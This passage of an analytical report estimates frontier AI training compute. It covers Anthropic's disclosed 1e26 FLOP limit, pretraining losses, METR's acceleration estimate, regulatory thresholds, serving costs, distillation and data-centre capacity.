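|---|---|---|
| 50,000 H100s | 3.0e26 | 1.5e26 |
| 25,000 H100s | 1.5e26 | 7.5e25 |

Neither change alone would bring the total below 1e26.

Less compute also implies a smaller model. If a developer trains a model on r tokens for each active parameter, the number of tokens D is r × N, and the usual formula C = 6 × N × D becomes

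N = √(C ÷ 6r)

Nesov assumed 120 tokens per active parameter. That gives about 650 billion active parameters and 77 trillion tokens for a training run of 3e26 FLOP, and about 320 billion active parameters for one of 7.5e25 FLOP.

A model that small was hard to reconcile with Anthropic's prices. Nesov had checked his estimates against the expected cost of serving the model and the resulting profit margin. The cost of processing a token is roughly proportional to the model's active parameters divided by the utilisation of the chips serving it. Halving the model's size would halve the cost and leave an implausibly high margin, unless the chips ran at around 30% utilisation instead of the 60–70% he had assumed.

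He compromised on 60 tokens per active parameter and 40% utilisation in serving. With these values, the formula gives about 450 billion active parameters and 27 trillion tokens. The cost per token is within about 15% of the original estimate, since 650 divided by 0.65 is 1,000 and 450 divided by 0.4 is about 1,100.

Under the revised estimate, RL could have used up to 2.5e25 FLOP, a third as much as pretraining, without exceeding the limit. But Anthropic disclosed only a limit, and other assumptions would also satisfy it. For example, 50,000 H100s running in a 16-bit format for 44 days would also deliver 7.5e25 FLOP. Nesov's original assumptions about chips, model size and prices were also consistent with one another, yet they led to a fourfold error.

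He also suggests how a newer model could take less compute than an older one. He thinks Anthropic keeps training its base models between releases, so later versions are overtrained. He says Opus 5 may be an early version of a new base that Anthropic trained further to make Opus 5.5. If so, it could have taken less compute than Opus 4.8, the final version of an older base. Anthropic has not described how the models are related.

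### Anthropic's pretraining losses

Together with the compute limit, Kaplan published pretraining losses for Claude models going back to 2023, in response to OpenAI, which had released its own series two weeks earlier. The table below gives the losses and the scores on Anthropic's capability index that 机器之心 lists. The article dates Fable 5.2 to September, but Anthropic's launch announcement gives November 9.

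| Model | Date | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | not listed |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 0.295 | not listed |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | not listed |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
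| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

These losses are far lower than OpenAI's, but Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* points out that the two companies measured loss on different datasets. The gap therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's base models are better, and only the changes within each series are informative.

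The three Sonnet models with a loss of 0.279 probably share a base model. If so, post-training produced most or all of the 10.5-point rise in their capability scores over eight months. A shared base also allows a small check of Epoch's compute estimates, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's total would include the pretraining behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus its own post-training. Its total should therefore be higher unless Anthropic put more post-training compute into the earlier model, but Epoch lists it as slightly lower (3.4e25 against 3.6e25). The difference is well within the error of either estimate.

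Mythos Preview and Fable 5 also have equal losses and may share a base. Opus models have smaller bases than Fable models, yet Opus 5.5 had a lower loss than Fable 5.1 did a month earlier. Anthropic probably achieved this with better methods or data, though it could also have trained the smaller model for longer. Nesov also credits new methods, which he thinks were worth about three times as much compute.

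The published numbers show a modest acceleration in the loss's decline for released models in 2026, though 机器之心 describes the decline that year as steep. The loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by 0.022 a year from Mythos Preview in April 2026 to Fable 5.2 in November. With the unreleased November model as the endpoint instead, the 2026 rate is 0.043 a year. That is 2.4 times the earlier rate, but well below the roughly sevenfold acceleration that Cotra and Denain found at OpenAI.

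### Whether Mythos and Fable exceeded 1e26 FLOP

At least one Claude model released in 2026 probably exceeded 1e26 FLOP. Kaplan and McCandlish wanted to show that capable models can fall below this level, yet they wrote "most" when "all" would have made their point better. The Mythos and Fable models are the most likely candidates because they are the largest.

Prices suggest a rough upper estimate. Mythos 5 costs $10 per million input tokens, twice as much as Opus 4.6, so it may have up to twice as many active parameters. If Anthropic trained both on the same number of tokens per parameter, pretraining compute grows with the square of the size, and Mythos 5 took up to four times as much. Nesov's revised figure for the Opus 4 models then gives

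4 × 7.5e25 = 3.0e26 FLOP

He uses the same number as a hypothetical value for Fable 5. Before the disclosure, one outside guess for Mythos 5 was 1.3e27 FLOP, more than four times as high. Both figures depend on guesses about model size, and prices reflect profit margins and competition as well as cost.

The losses are consistent with a total above 1e26 FLOP, but also with a lower one. Reducing the loss from 0.279 to 0.250 takes nine times as much compute under the formula used for OpenAI's models, with the lowest possible loss set to zero. Multiplying Epoch's figure of 3.6e25 FLOP for Claude 3.5 Sonnet by nine gives about 3.2e26 for Mythos Preview. But the two models came out 22 months apart. If algorithms improved threefold a year over that time, the improvement would have had the same effect as 7.5 times as much compute, and Mythos Preview would have needed only about 4.3e25 FLOP. Both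 figures would be higher with a more realistic lowest possible loss, above zero.

Anthropic's next large model will probably use more compute than any of these. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on safety and security. Nesov expects that run to use about 1.5e27 FLOP in a 16-bit format. He previously expected 6e27 in an 8-bit format. If he is roughly right, Anthropic still sees considerable value in a larger run.

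### How much of the progress comes from better methods

Kaplan argues that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, so a model's training compute is a poor guide to what it can do. He thinks a developer could possibly stay at the frontier without any run above 1e26 FLOP, even if it didn't limit the speed of its own research. But he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers need large amounts of it to run experiments and generate synthetic data, and little of that work counts towards the final model's training compute.

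McCandlish adds that AI systems are taking over more of the research into algorithms, so capabilities could improve faster even if training runs do not grow much, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic from inside the company, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

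According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main estimate was that the capability scores of Anthropic's models were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though it thought other factors had played a larger role in late 2025.

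When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4 times. This may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, citing the risk of helping competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check how METR ruled out compute.

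*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, suggests another explanation for why Anthropic's capability scores began rising faster in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale RL later than OpenAI, whose scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. OpenAI's acceleration came before AI agents were good enough to help much, which is odd if AI assistance caused Anthropic's similar one.

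That explanation is compatible with METR's finding on compute, because a developer can shift compute from pretraining to RL without its total compute growing faster. The explanation fits late 2025 better than 2026, when Anthropic also began to improve its base models quickly. RL after pretraining cannot explain the fall in loss from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2. Both explanations still support Kaplan's narrower point that the compute of a single run is a poor guide to how fast Anthropic's models are improving.

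### The legal thresholds

Anthropic disclosed the limit partly because some laws use training compute to decide which models to regulate. According to 机器之心, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 1e26 FLOP as a threshold for safety obligations. The EU's AI Act uses 1e25. If many leading Claude models are below 1e26, a law that relies on that number alone won't cover them. McCandlish said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had escaped regulation because of this threshold.

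Anthropic had called the 1e26 threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026, it has proposed lowering the threshold to 1e25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and that its models between the two thresholds are therefore more capable, according to IT之家. He acknowledged that revealing the limit hurt Anthropic competitively but said the issue had become too important to keep the limit secret.

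## Serving cost and distillation as reasons for smaller models

GPT-5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and most of Anthropic's 2026 models probably took less compute to train than the largest models already on the market. A common explanation is that small models are cheaper to serve (run for users), but this doesn't by itself explain a small training run. Getting the same quality from fewer parameters requires training on much more data, which raises the training compute.

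### What serving costs

Serving a model requires only the forward pass. For a model with N active parameters, serving T tokens takes about 2 × N × T operations, while training on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D, so serving uses more compute than training once T exceeds 3D. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, so serving it would pass that point after about 47 trillion tokens, or about 470 days at 100 billion tokens a day.

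Serving overtakes training much sooner when measured in chip time, because generating text token by token uses chips inefficiently. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) puts typical utilisation at 40–60% in training and as low as 1% in generation. If serving averaged a tenth of training's utilisation, serving Llama 3.1 405B would match the chip time used to train it after 4.7 trillion tokens, or 47 days at the same rate.

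Serving already takes a large share of some developers' chips. Transformer cites an estimate that serving uses 44% of OpenAI's compute. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve them.

### Smaller models trained for longer

The usual rule for choosing a model's size does not account for the cost of serving the model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that to get the lowest pretraining loss from a fixed amount of training compute, parameters and data should be increased at the same rate, at about 20 tokens per parameter. This is known as the Chinchilla rule, after a model they trained with it. A model with the best balance of parameters and data is called compute-optimal.

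Sardana and colleagues instead fix the loss and look for the cheapest way to both train and serve a model that reaches it:

minimise 6 × N × D + 2 × N × T, while L(N, D) stays at the chosen loss

Here T is the number of tokens the model will serve in its lifetime. If T is zero, the best model is the compute-optimal one. As T grows, the best model gets smaller and needs more training data. Training a model on more data than is compute-optimal for its size is called overtraining.

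A published scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from size and data, makes it possible to calculate the trade-off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that an optimisation error had distorted one of the DeepMind team's fits. They extracted 240 training runs from a published chart and obtained

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 ÷ N^0.3478 + 2085.43 ÷ D^0.3658

The first term is the lowest possible loss. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training data grows. By this formula, a compute-optimal model with 100 billion parameters needs 1.81 trillion tokens and reaches a loss of 1.958. Halving the model's size raises the second term from 0.072 to 0.092. To reach the same loss, the developer has to reduce the third term from 0.068 to 0.049, which takes 4.56 trillion tokens.

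| | 100 billion parameters | 50 billion | 25 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.81 trillion | 4.56 trillion | 32 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 18 | 91 | about 1,300 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.09e24 | 1.37e24 | 4.85e24 |
| Serving compute per trillion tokens (FLOP) | 2.0e23 | 1.0e23 | 0.5e23 |
| Cheaper overall than the 100-billion model after | | 2.8 trillion served tokens | 25 trillion |

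The 50-billion-parameter model takes about 2.8e23 FLOP more to train but saves 1e11 FLOP on every token it serves, so it uses less compute overall after 2.8 trillion tokens. After 10 trillion served tokens, training and serving together total 2.4e24 FLOP for the smaller model and 3.1e24 for the larger one.

According to the formula, a second halving takes much more training compute, and below about 15 billion parameters no amount of data would be enough. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter and found that loss kept falling even at the highest ratios, but more slowly than a formula fitted at ordinary ratios predicts. The 25-billion-parameter model would therefore probably need more than 32 trillion tokens.

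"Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" gives the example of a developer that wants the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens. The developer can save 28% of its total FLOP by training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data. Counting money instead of FLOP strengthens the case for small models, because serving uses chips less efficiently than training does. For a developer that wants the quality of a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens, following the Chinchilla rule wastes only 1.3% of total FLOP but costs 36% more than the cheapest choice. To make this calculation, the developer has to predict demand before training starts.

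### When a smaller model means a smaller run

In the table above, every reduction in model size increases training compute. Meta followed this pattern with its small Llama models. It trained the first 7-billion-parameter Llama on 1 trillion tokens and, a year later, trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion. The models are nearly the same size, but training compute rose by a factor of 17, from 4.2e22 to 7.2e23 FLOP.

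Serving cost leads to a smaller training run only if the developer doesn't compensate for the missing parameters with more data. The developer may stop early because extra data helps a small model less and less. Doubling the training compute of the 50-billion-parameter model lowers its loss by 0.011, while doubling a compute-optimal run of the same starting size lowers it by 0.016. The developer may also run out of text. If serving constraints limit a model to 140 billion active parameters, pretraining it with 2e26 FLOP would take about 240 trillion tokens, most of the 300 trillion that Epoch estimates humans have ever made public.

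Compute may also be more useful outside pretraining. For GPT-5, OpenAI could get larger gains from post-training than from more pretraining. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that the choice is a three-way trade-off between pretraining, post-training and serving. When chips are scarce, serving a popular model leaves less compute for training the next one, whatever its size.

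Better methods can also reduce the compute needed for a given quality, but companies do not have to respond by using less compute. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued in January 2025 that companies typically spend more on training when it becomes more efficient, because a smarter model is so valuable. Total spending on compute at his own company, Anthropic, has grown very fast, as he expected, but the company later disclosed that most of its 2026 models still took less than 1e26 FLOP.

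### GPT-4.5 and the memory of a server

GPT-4.5 shows how serving costs can make a large model unattractive. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times the prices of the GPT-4o version used in ChatGPT. A trillion output tokens would have cost customers $150 million, about as much as a training run of 1e26 FLOP. In April 2025, less than two months after the launch, OpenAI announced it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its developer API. It did so in July and recommended GPT-4.1, which it described as much cheaper and faster, and similar or better on many tasks.

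The gap in price between GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o was probably larger than the gap in size. If OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with 2.1e26 FLOP and GPT-4o with 3.8e25, GPT-4.5 took 5.5 times as much compute. It could then have had ten times as many active parameters only if OpenAI had trained it on about half as many tokens, which seems unlikely for a newer and larger model. Part of the price difference probably reflects how inefficiently servers ran very large models in early 2025.

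The main limit was memory, which had probably also held back reinforcement learning on Grok 4. A server must hold the model's parameters as well as data about every conversation in progress, and the model uses that data each time it generates a token. If a model is too large for one eight-chip server, each token has to pass through several servers in turn, which slows generation.

The table below assumes that 4-bit parameters fill half of the memory. The last column gives the time the chips take to read all their memory once.

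| System | Fast memory | Parameters that fit | Time to read all memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight H100s | 0.64 TB | 0.64 trillion | 20 ms |
| Eight H200s | 1.1 TB | 1.1 trillion | 30 ms |
| GB200 NVL72 rack (72 chips) | more than 13 TB | about 14 trillion | 24 ms |

GPT-4.5's size is not public, but a compute-optimal model trained with 2.1e26 FLOP would have about 540 billion active parameters, at 120 training tokens per active parameter. If one in eight parameters was active, the total would be 4.3 trillion, enough to need four H200 servers. Each pass through the model would take about 75 milliseconds, with each server spending 15 milliseconds reading parameters and the four together spending about 15 more on conversation data. That would limit each user to 13 tokens a second, or 40 with a technique that drafts several tokens ahead and yields about three per pass. Delays between servers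 would reduce both figures.

The same model would use less than a fifth of the memory in one GB200 NVL72 rack. Even if conversation data filled much of the rest, reading it all would take only 24 milliseconds, so the same drafting technique would allow up to about 125 tokens a second. Developers didn't have these racks in large numbers until late 2025, so before then a compute-optimal model from a run of 2e26 FLOP was too large to serve quickly on Nvidia hardware. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra suggests a model with about 1.2 trillion active parameters and perhaps 9 trillion in total, which would fit in a single rack.

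Prices have fallen accordingly. Astra costs less than a seventh as much as GPT-4.5 for input tokens and a third as much for output tokens, although it probably took several times as much compute to train. Competition and better methods may account for some of the difference in price.

Memory limits are a weaker explanation for Google, whose TPU pods had connected thousands of chips for years. They also don't explain why OpenAI never released a reasoning version of GPT-4.5 once it had enough of the new racks. By then, OpenAI may have had better base models in training.

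Before GPT-4.5 came out, Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) argued in *Scaling Laws*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, that a developer can spread the cost of training a huge model over many users and internal projects, but has to be careful about releasing one that is uneconomical to serve. With distillation, the developer can benefit from the huge model without serving it.

### How distillation works

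In ordinary pretraining, an algorithm compares the model's prediction with the next token in the text. If the text reads "she poured a cup of tea", the only correct answer after "cup of" is "tea", and "coffee" counts as just as wrong as "gravel".

Distillation adds a larger model, the teacher, which processes the same text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It might give "tea" 50%, "coffee" 40% and "gravel" almost nothing. The algorithm then adjusts the smaller model, the student, to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The student gets information about many possible tokens at each step instead of just one. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers still disagree about why this works so well.

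Developers can combine the two comparisons:

student's loss = (1 − λ) × loss against the actual token + λ × loss against the teacher's probabilities

With λ at 0, this is ordinary pretraining, and with λ at 1, the student learns only from the teacher. The developer repeats the process over trillions of tokens, usually without changing the teacher. In a looser form of distillation, the teacher writes text and the student trains on it like any other text. This works even if the teacher's probabilities are unavailable.

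Training a student model can take far less compute than training its teacher. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% of the compute used to train the teacher.

Busbridge and colleagues compared distillation with ordinary training, using teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They found that distillation works better if a suitable teacher already exists or if the developer will also use the teacher for something else. If a developer has to train a teacher for just one student, it gets a better student by putting all of the compute into ordinary training. The advantage of distillation also disappears when the student has enough data and compute, so a heavily overtrained student may gain little.

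A better teacher does not always produce a better student either. If the teacher is too strong, the student can't imitate it well enough to benefit, and the student's loss starts to rise. These experiments were far smaller than the training runs of leading models, so the exact thresholds may not apply at that scale.

### Llama 4, Gemini Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Meta credits the quality of Scout and Maverick to distillation from a teacher model, Behemoth. It trained Maverick on both the actual tokens and Behemoth's probabilities, changing the weight between them during training. Meta calls this codistillation because Behemoth was still in training. Behemoth had to process its own training data anyway, so Meta could reuse the resulting probabilities for most of Maverick's training data. Capacity Media's *Meet Meta’s Llama 4* quotes Meta as saying that this spreads the cost of running the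 teacher.

Google has used distillation for its cheaper Flash models since Gemini 1.5. According to the Gemini 2.5 technical report, Google trains Flash and smaller models on a larger teacher model's next-token probabilities, storing only some of them for each token to save space. The report describes the gain in quality as significant. Google does not publish the compute used for the teacher or the smaller models, so the saving is unknown.

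Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a disputed case. Anthropic had announced a larger model, Claude 3.5 Opus, but never released it. In December 2024, Patel and colleagues reported that Anthropic had finished training Opus and that it performed well. They wrote that Anthropic used Opus to generate training data and judge answers during reinforcement learning instead of selling it, and that this greatly improved the new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October. The improved Sonnet cost about the same to serve as before, so there was little economic reason to release Opus.

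A month later, Amodei denied that any larger or more expensive model had been involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, "contrary to some rumors". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* presents this as a rejection of the story about Opus. But Amodei also wrote that Sonnet was trained 9 to 12 months earlier, between about January and April 2024. Those dates fit the original version from June 2024, while the claim about Opus concerns the October update, so both accounts could be true.

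The June and October versions have equal pretraining losses, which fits the claim that Anthropic used Opus in post-training, but ordinary post-training would also leave the loss unchanged. The denial is clear and comes from someone who would know, so it is strong evidence that the June model had no larger teacher. The only evidence that the October model had one is a report with unnamed sources.

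### Counting the teacher's compute

Busbridge and colleagues divide the cost of distillation into three parts. With S for the student and T for the teacher, the usual approximations give

total = 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

The three terms are the student's training, the teacher's forward passes over the student's data, and the teacher's own training. For a student, Epoch's database lists only the first. For Maverick, the other two are much larger because its teacher, Behemoth, has 17 times as many active parameters. The calculations below use Epoch's preliminary figure of 5.2e25 FLOP for Behemoth.

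| Compute included | Total (FLOP) | Compared with Maverick alone |
|---|---|---|
| Maverick's own pretraining | 2.2e24 | 1x |
| With Behemoth's forward passes on all 22 trillion tokens | 1.5e25 | 7x |
| With half of Behemoth's pretraining, the rest assigned to Scout | 2.8e25 | 13x |
| With all of Behemoth's pretraining, reusing its outputs | 5.4e25 | 24x |
| With all of Behemoth's pretraining and separate forward passes | 6.7e25 | 30x |

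Because Meta reused most of Behemoth's outputs, the third and fourth rows are closest to the compute it actually used. The choice between them depends on how Behemoth's pretraining is counted. That pretraining happened once, so assigning all of it to both students would count it twice. Meta used about 5.8e25 FLOP for the three models together, around 50% more than for Llama 3.1 405B.

So Maverick's small total does not mean that Meta had stopped doing large runs. Meta had also planned to release the teacher, Behemoth, which would have justified the cost of training it even with only two students. After Meta shelved Behemoth, Scout and Maverick were the only public products of that run.

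### Whether OpenAI could have distilled a larger model

Distillation weakens the argument that serving costs forced OpenAI to train GPT-5 with less compute. As Epoch AI points out, OpenAI could have distilled a larger model, such as GPT-4.5, into a smaller one. Serving costs limit the size of the model that customers use, but a developer can still train a larger one to distill from.

The objection has practical limits, because training a new teacher larger than GPT-4.5 and then distilling it would have taken many months, and OpenAI was in a hurry. The results of Busbridge and colleagues also suggest that a new teacher would have been worth training only if OpenAI had several uses for it, which it probably did, since it had a whole family of models to improve. Serving costs are therefore a good explanation for GPT-5's apparent size, but the smaller training run had more to do with the returns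 from post-training and the shortage of time and chips.

OpenAI may have used GPT-4.5 to generate training data for GPT-5, but GPT-4.5 has its own entry in Epoch's list. If a developer keeps its teacher model secret, as Patel and colleagues claim Anthropic did with Claude 3.5 Opus, the teacher's training run will be missing from any list of released models, even if it was the developer's largest.

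## The largest clusters and how much of them one training run uses

xAI pretrained Grok 3 on all 100,000 H100s in Colossus, at that time the largest AI data centre in the world. Two years after Colossus opened, the largest data centre was about 11 times as fast, but the largest known training run, GPT-6 Astra's, had probably taken only two to three times as much compute as Grok 3. Developers use most of the added hardware for experiments and for serving customers, and some of it opened too late to train any model yet released.

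### The largest data centres

Epoch AI estimates the capacity of data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. It gives the results in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total peak speed. These are some of the sites that have held the record:

| Date | Largest site | Users | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | xAI | 100,000 |
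| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Anthropic | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | OpenAI, Microsoft | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | Anthropic | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | about 1.16 million |

The last figure is inferred from a comparison with a Chinese site. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, updated in November 2026, lists Colossus 2 as the world's largest data centre and puts Huawei's Horinger site at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* entry lists that site at 81,000 H100-equivalents. Because the 7% is rounded, Colossus 2 could have anywhere from 1.08 to 1.25 million H100-equivalents.

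The computing power of the largest cluster doubled every seven months from August 2024, or 3.3x a year. When Epoch AI simulated errors in its data, the rate varied from 2.3x to 5.1x a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 study, found that the computing power of the leading systems doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, or 2.5x a year. Growth may have sped up since then, but the ranges of the two estimates overlap. Power capacity at the largest site has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months, because chips now do more work per watt.

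### GPT-4-sized runs per month

In December 2025, Lee calculated that Fairwater Atlanta could do 23 training runs as large as GPT-4's every month. Over the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took, it could do about 70 of them in parallel. The method compares the site's speed in a 16-bit format with GPT-4's training compute. With 370,000 H100-equivalents, a result of 23 corresponds to about 50% utilisation:

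370,000 × 9.89e14 × 0.5 × 30.4 × 86,400 ÷ 2.1e25 ≈ 23

At 40% utilisation the result would be 18. The comparison with GPT-4 makes the site sound larger than it was by 2025 standards, since training Grok 4 took about as much compute as 23 GPT-4 training runs.

Lee also expected Colossus 2 to more than double Atlanta's figure by the end of 2026, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to exceed 225 runs a month by the end of 2027. Newer capacity estimates, at the same 50% utilisation, give these results:

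| Site | Date of capacity estimate | H100-equivalents | GPT-4-sized runs a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Atlanta | June 2026 (projected) | 740,000 | 46 |
| Colossus 2 | November 2026 | about 1.16 million | 72 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | May 2026 | 450,000 | 28 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | February 2027 (projected) | 890,000 | 55 |

Colossus 2 has comfortably passed its forecast. The forecast for Wisconsin looks out of date. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected 890,000 H100-equivalents there by February 2027, but 225 runs a month would take about 3.6 million. Epoch AI also did not expect the site to hold the record at any point up to early 2028.

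### Ceilings for a single run

A 90-day run at 40% utilisation in a 16-bit format gets about 3.1e21 FLOP from each H100-equivalent. Multiplying this by a site's capacity in H100-equivalents gives the most compute a run of that length could use there. In the table, all chips are assumed to run 16-bit operations at half their 8-bit speed, as H100s do.

| Hardware | H100-equivalents | Ceiling (FLOP) | Largest known run (FLOP) | Run as share of ceiling |
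|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s, late 2024 | 100,000 | 3.1e26 | Grok 3, 3.1e26–4.6e26 | 100–150% |
| New Carlisle, end of 2025 | 470,000 | 1.4e27 | Grok 4, 5e26 | 35% |
| 400,000 GB200s, 2026 | 1.0 million | 3.1e27 | GPT-6 Astra, 1e27 | 32% |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1.16 million | 3.6e27 | GPT-6 Astra, 1e27 | 28% |

A run's share can exceed 100% if it lasts longer than 90 days or reaches a higher utilisation than assumed. Training in an 8-bit format would roughly double every ceiling.

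The second row compares xAI's Grok 4 run with a cluster that Anthropic uses, which reached this size more than five months after Grok 4 came out. xAI's own 200,000 chips could supply at most 6.2e26 FLOP. Grok 4's estimated total is 80% of that, although part of the total may be pretraining that xAI had already done for Grok 3.

The third row needs a similar correction because its cluster of 400,000 GB200s matches the size that Epoch AI projected OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, would reach by November 2026, two months after Astra's release. Abilene had about 250,000 H100-equivalents from late December 2025 until at least late March 2026, and 510,000 by May 23. The ceilings for those two sizes are 7.7e26 and 1.6e27 FLOP.

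The smaller size equals 100,000 GB200s, about the number OpenAI mentioned for Astra's pretraining. They would have needed 117 days, and there was enough time for that. From late December to the end of July, the whole Abilene site could have performed about 2.5e27 FLOP, 2.5 times the estimate for Astra. So OpenAI may well have used every chip at Abilene for several months, even though Astra's compute looks small compared with what the clusters running at its release could perform.

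Other developers used far less of their available compute. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took under 1e26 FLOP, which New Carlisle at its December 2025 size could deliver in about six days. Meta's Prometheus had a ceiling of 1.5e27 FLOP in March 2026, but pretraining Muse Spark Open probably took about 1e25 FLOP or less. Cluster size cannot have limited the training of these models.

### The delay between a cluster and its model

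Colossus 2's ceiling in November 2026 was 3.6 times Astra's estimated compute. If Astra was trained on the first half of Abilene, three factors explain the gap. The record for site size grew 2.5x between December 2025, when that half of Abilene was ready, and November 2026. In December, Abilene was only about half the size of the largest site, which accounts for a factor of 1.9. The third factor narrows the gap, because a 117-day run gets 1.3 times as much compute from a site as a 90-day run.

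More than half of the gap therefore comes from delay. Astra came out 253 days after Abilene reached 250,000 H100-equivalents, while Grok 3 came out 168 days after Colossus opened. A developer has to test the cluster, pretrain and post-train the model, and test it for safety, and by the time it finishes, someone has opened a larger site.

Installing the chips also takes time. The cooling that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted at Colossus 2 was in place by August 22, 2025, but Epoch AI dates the first operating chips to about two months later, in October. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that chips are first used 1.5 to 6 months after they are sold. Epoch's opening dates can be off by three months even for the largest sites, which is enough to change the calculation for Abilene considerably.

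If the largest clusters stopped growing fast, the next generation of training runs would catch up with them, and the gap due to delay would close. That may happen soon, since Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. A run that starts on a cluster of that size in early 2027 could finish while the cluster is still among the largest.

### Experiments and final runs

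A training run also uses only a small part of a company's compute. OpenAI ended 2025 with about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and Abilene held only 15% of them. At 40% utilisation, that fleet could perform about 2.1e28 FLOP in a year. Astra's 1e27 FLOP is less than 5% of that, and the fleet kept growing in 2026.

The best figures on the share of compute used for final training runs are for 2024, when OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D). *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that 9.6% of that went to the final runs of released models, including GPT-4.5. Most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. OpenAI's whole cloud bill for the year was reportedly $6.8 billion,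 so final runs took about 7% of the total.

Two Chinese developers spent their R&D compute in a similar way. Denain and Wu took the spending figures from the companies' stock market listing documents and estimated the cost of the final training runs from each model's training compute.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
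| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax fits the idea that companies behind the frontier might need fewer experiments because they can copy what has worked for others, but Z.ai does not. Also, about 40% of MiniMax's training cost comes from a rough guess for a single video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%.

These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP, since chips often sit idle between experiments or while engineers fix failed jobs. If final runs reached 40% utilisation and everything else 20%, final runs that received a tenth of the spending would use 18% of the FLOP. Other work would still use more than four fifths of R&D compute.

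OpenAI's reported cloud bill rose to $16.3 billion in 2025. If 44% of that went to serving models, the share Transformer cites, about $9 billion was left for research and training, nearly twice as much as in 2024. There is no comparable estimate of how much of the $9 billion went into final training runs.

Experiments will probably keep taking most of the research budget. Developers use them to find methods that let a smaller run match a larger one, and unlike a large pretraining run, they can use many small clusters in different places. AI agents that do research are adding to the demand for compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was recently doubling about every month.

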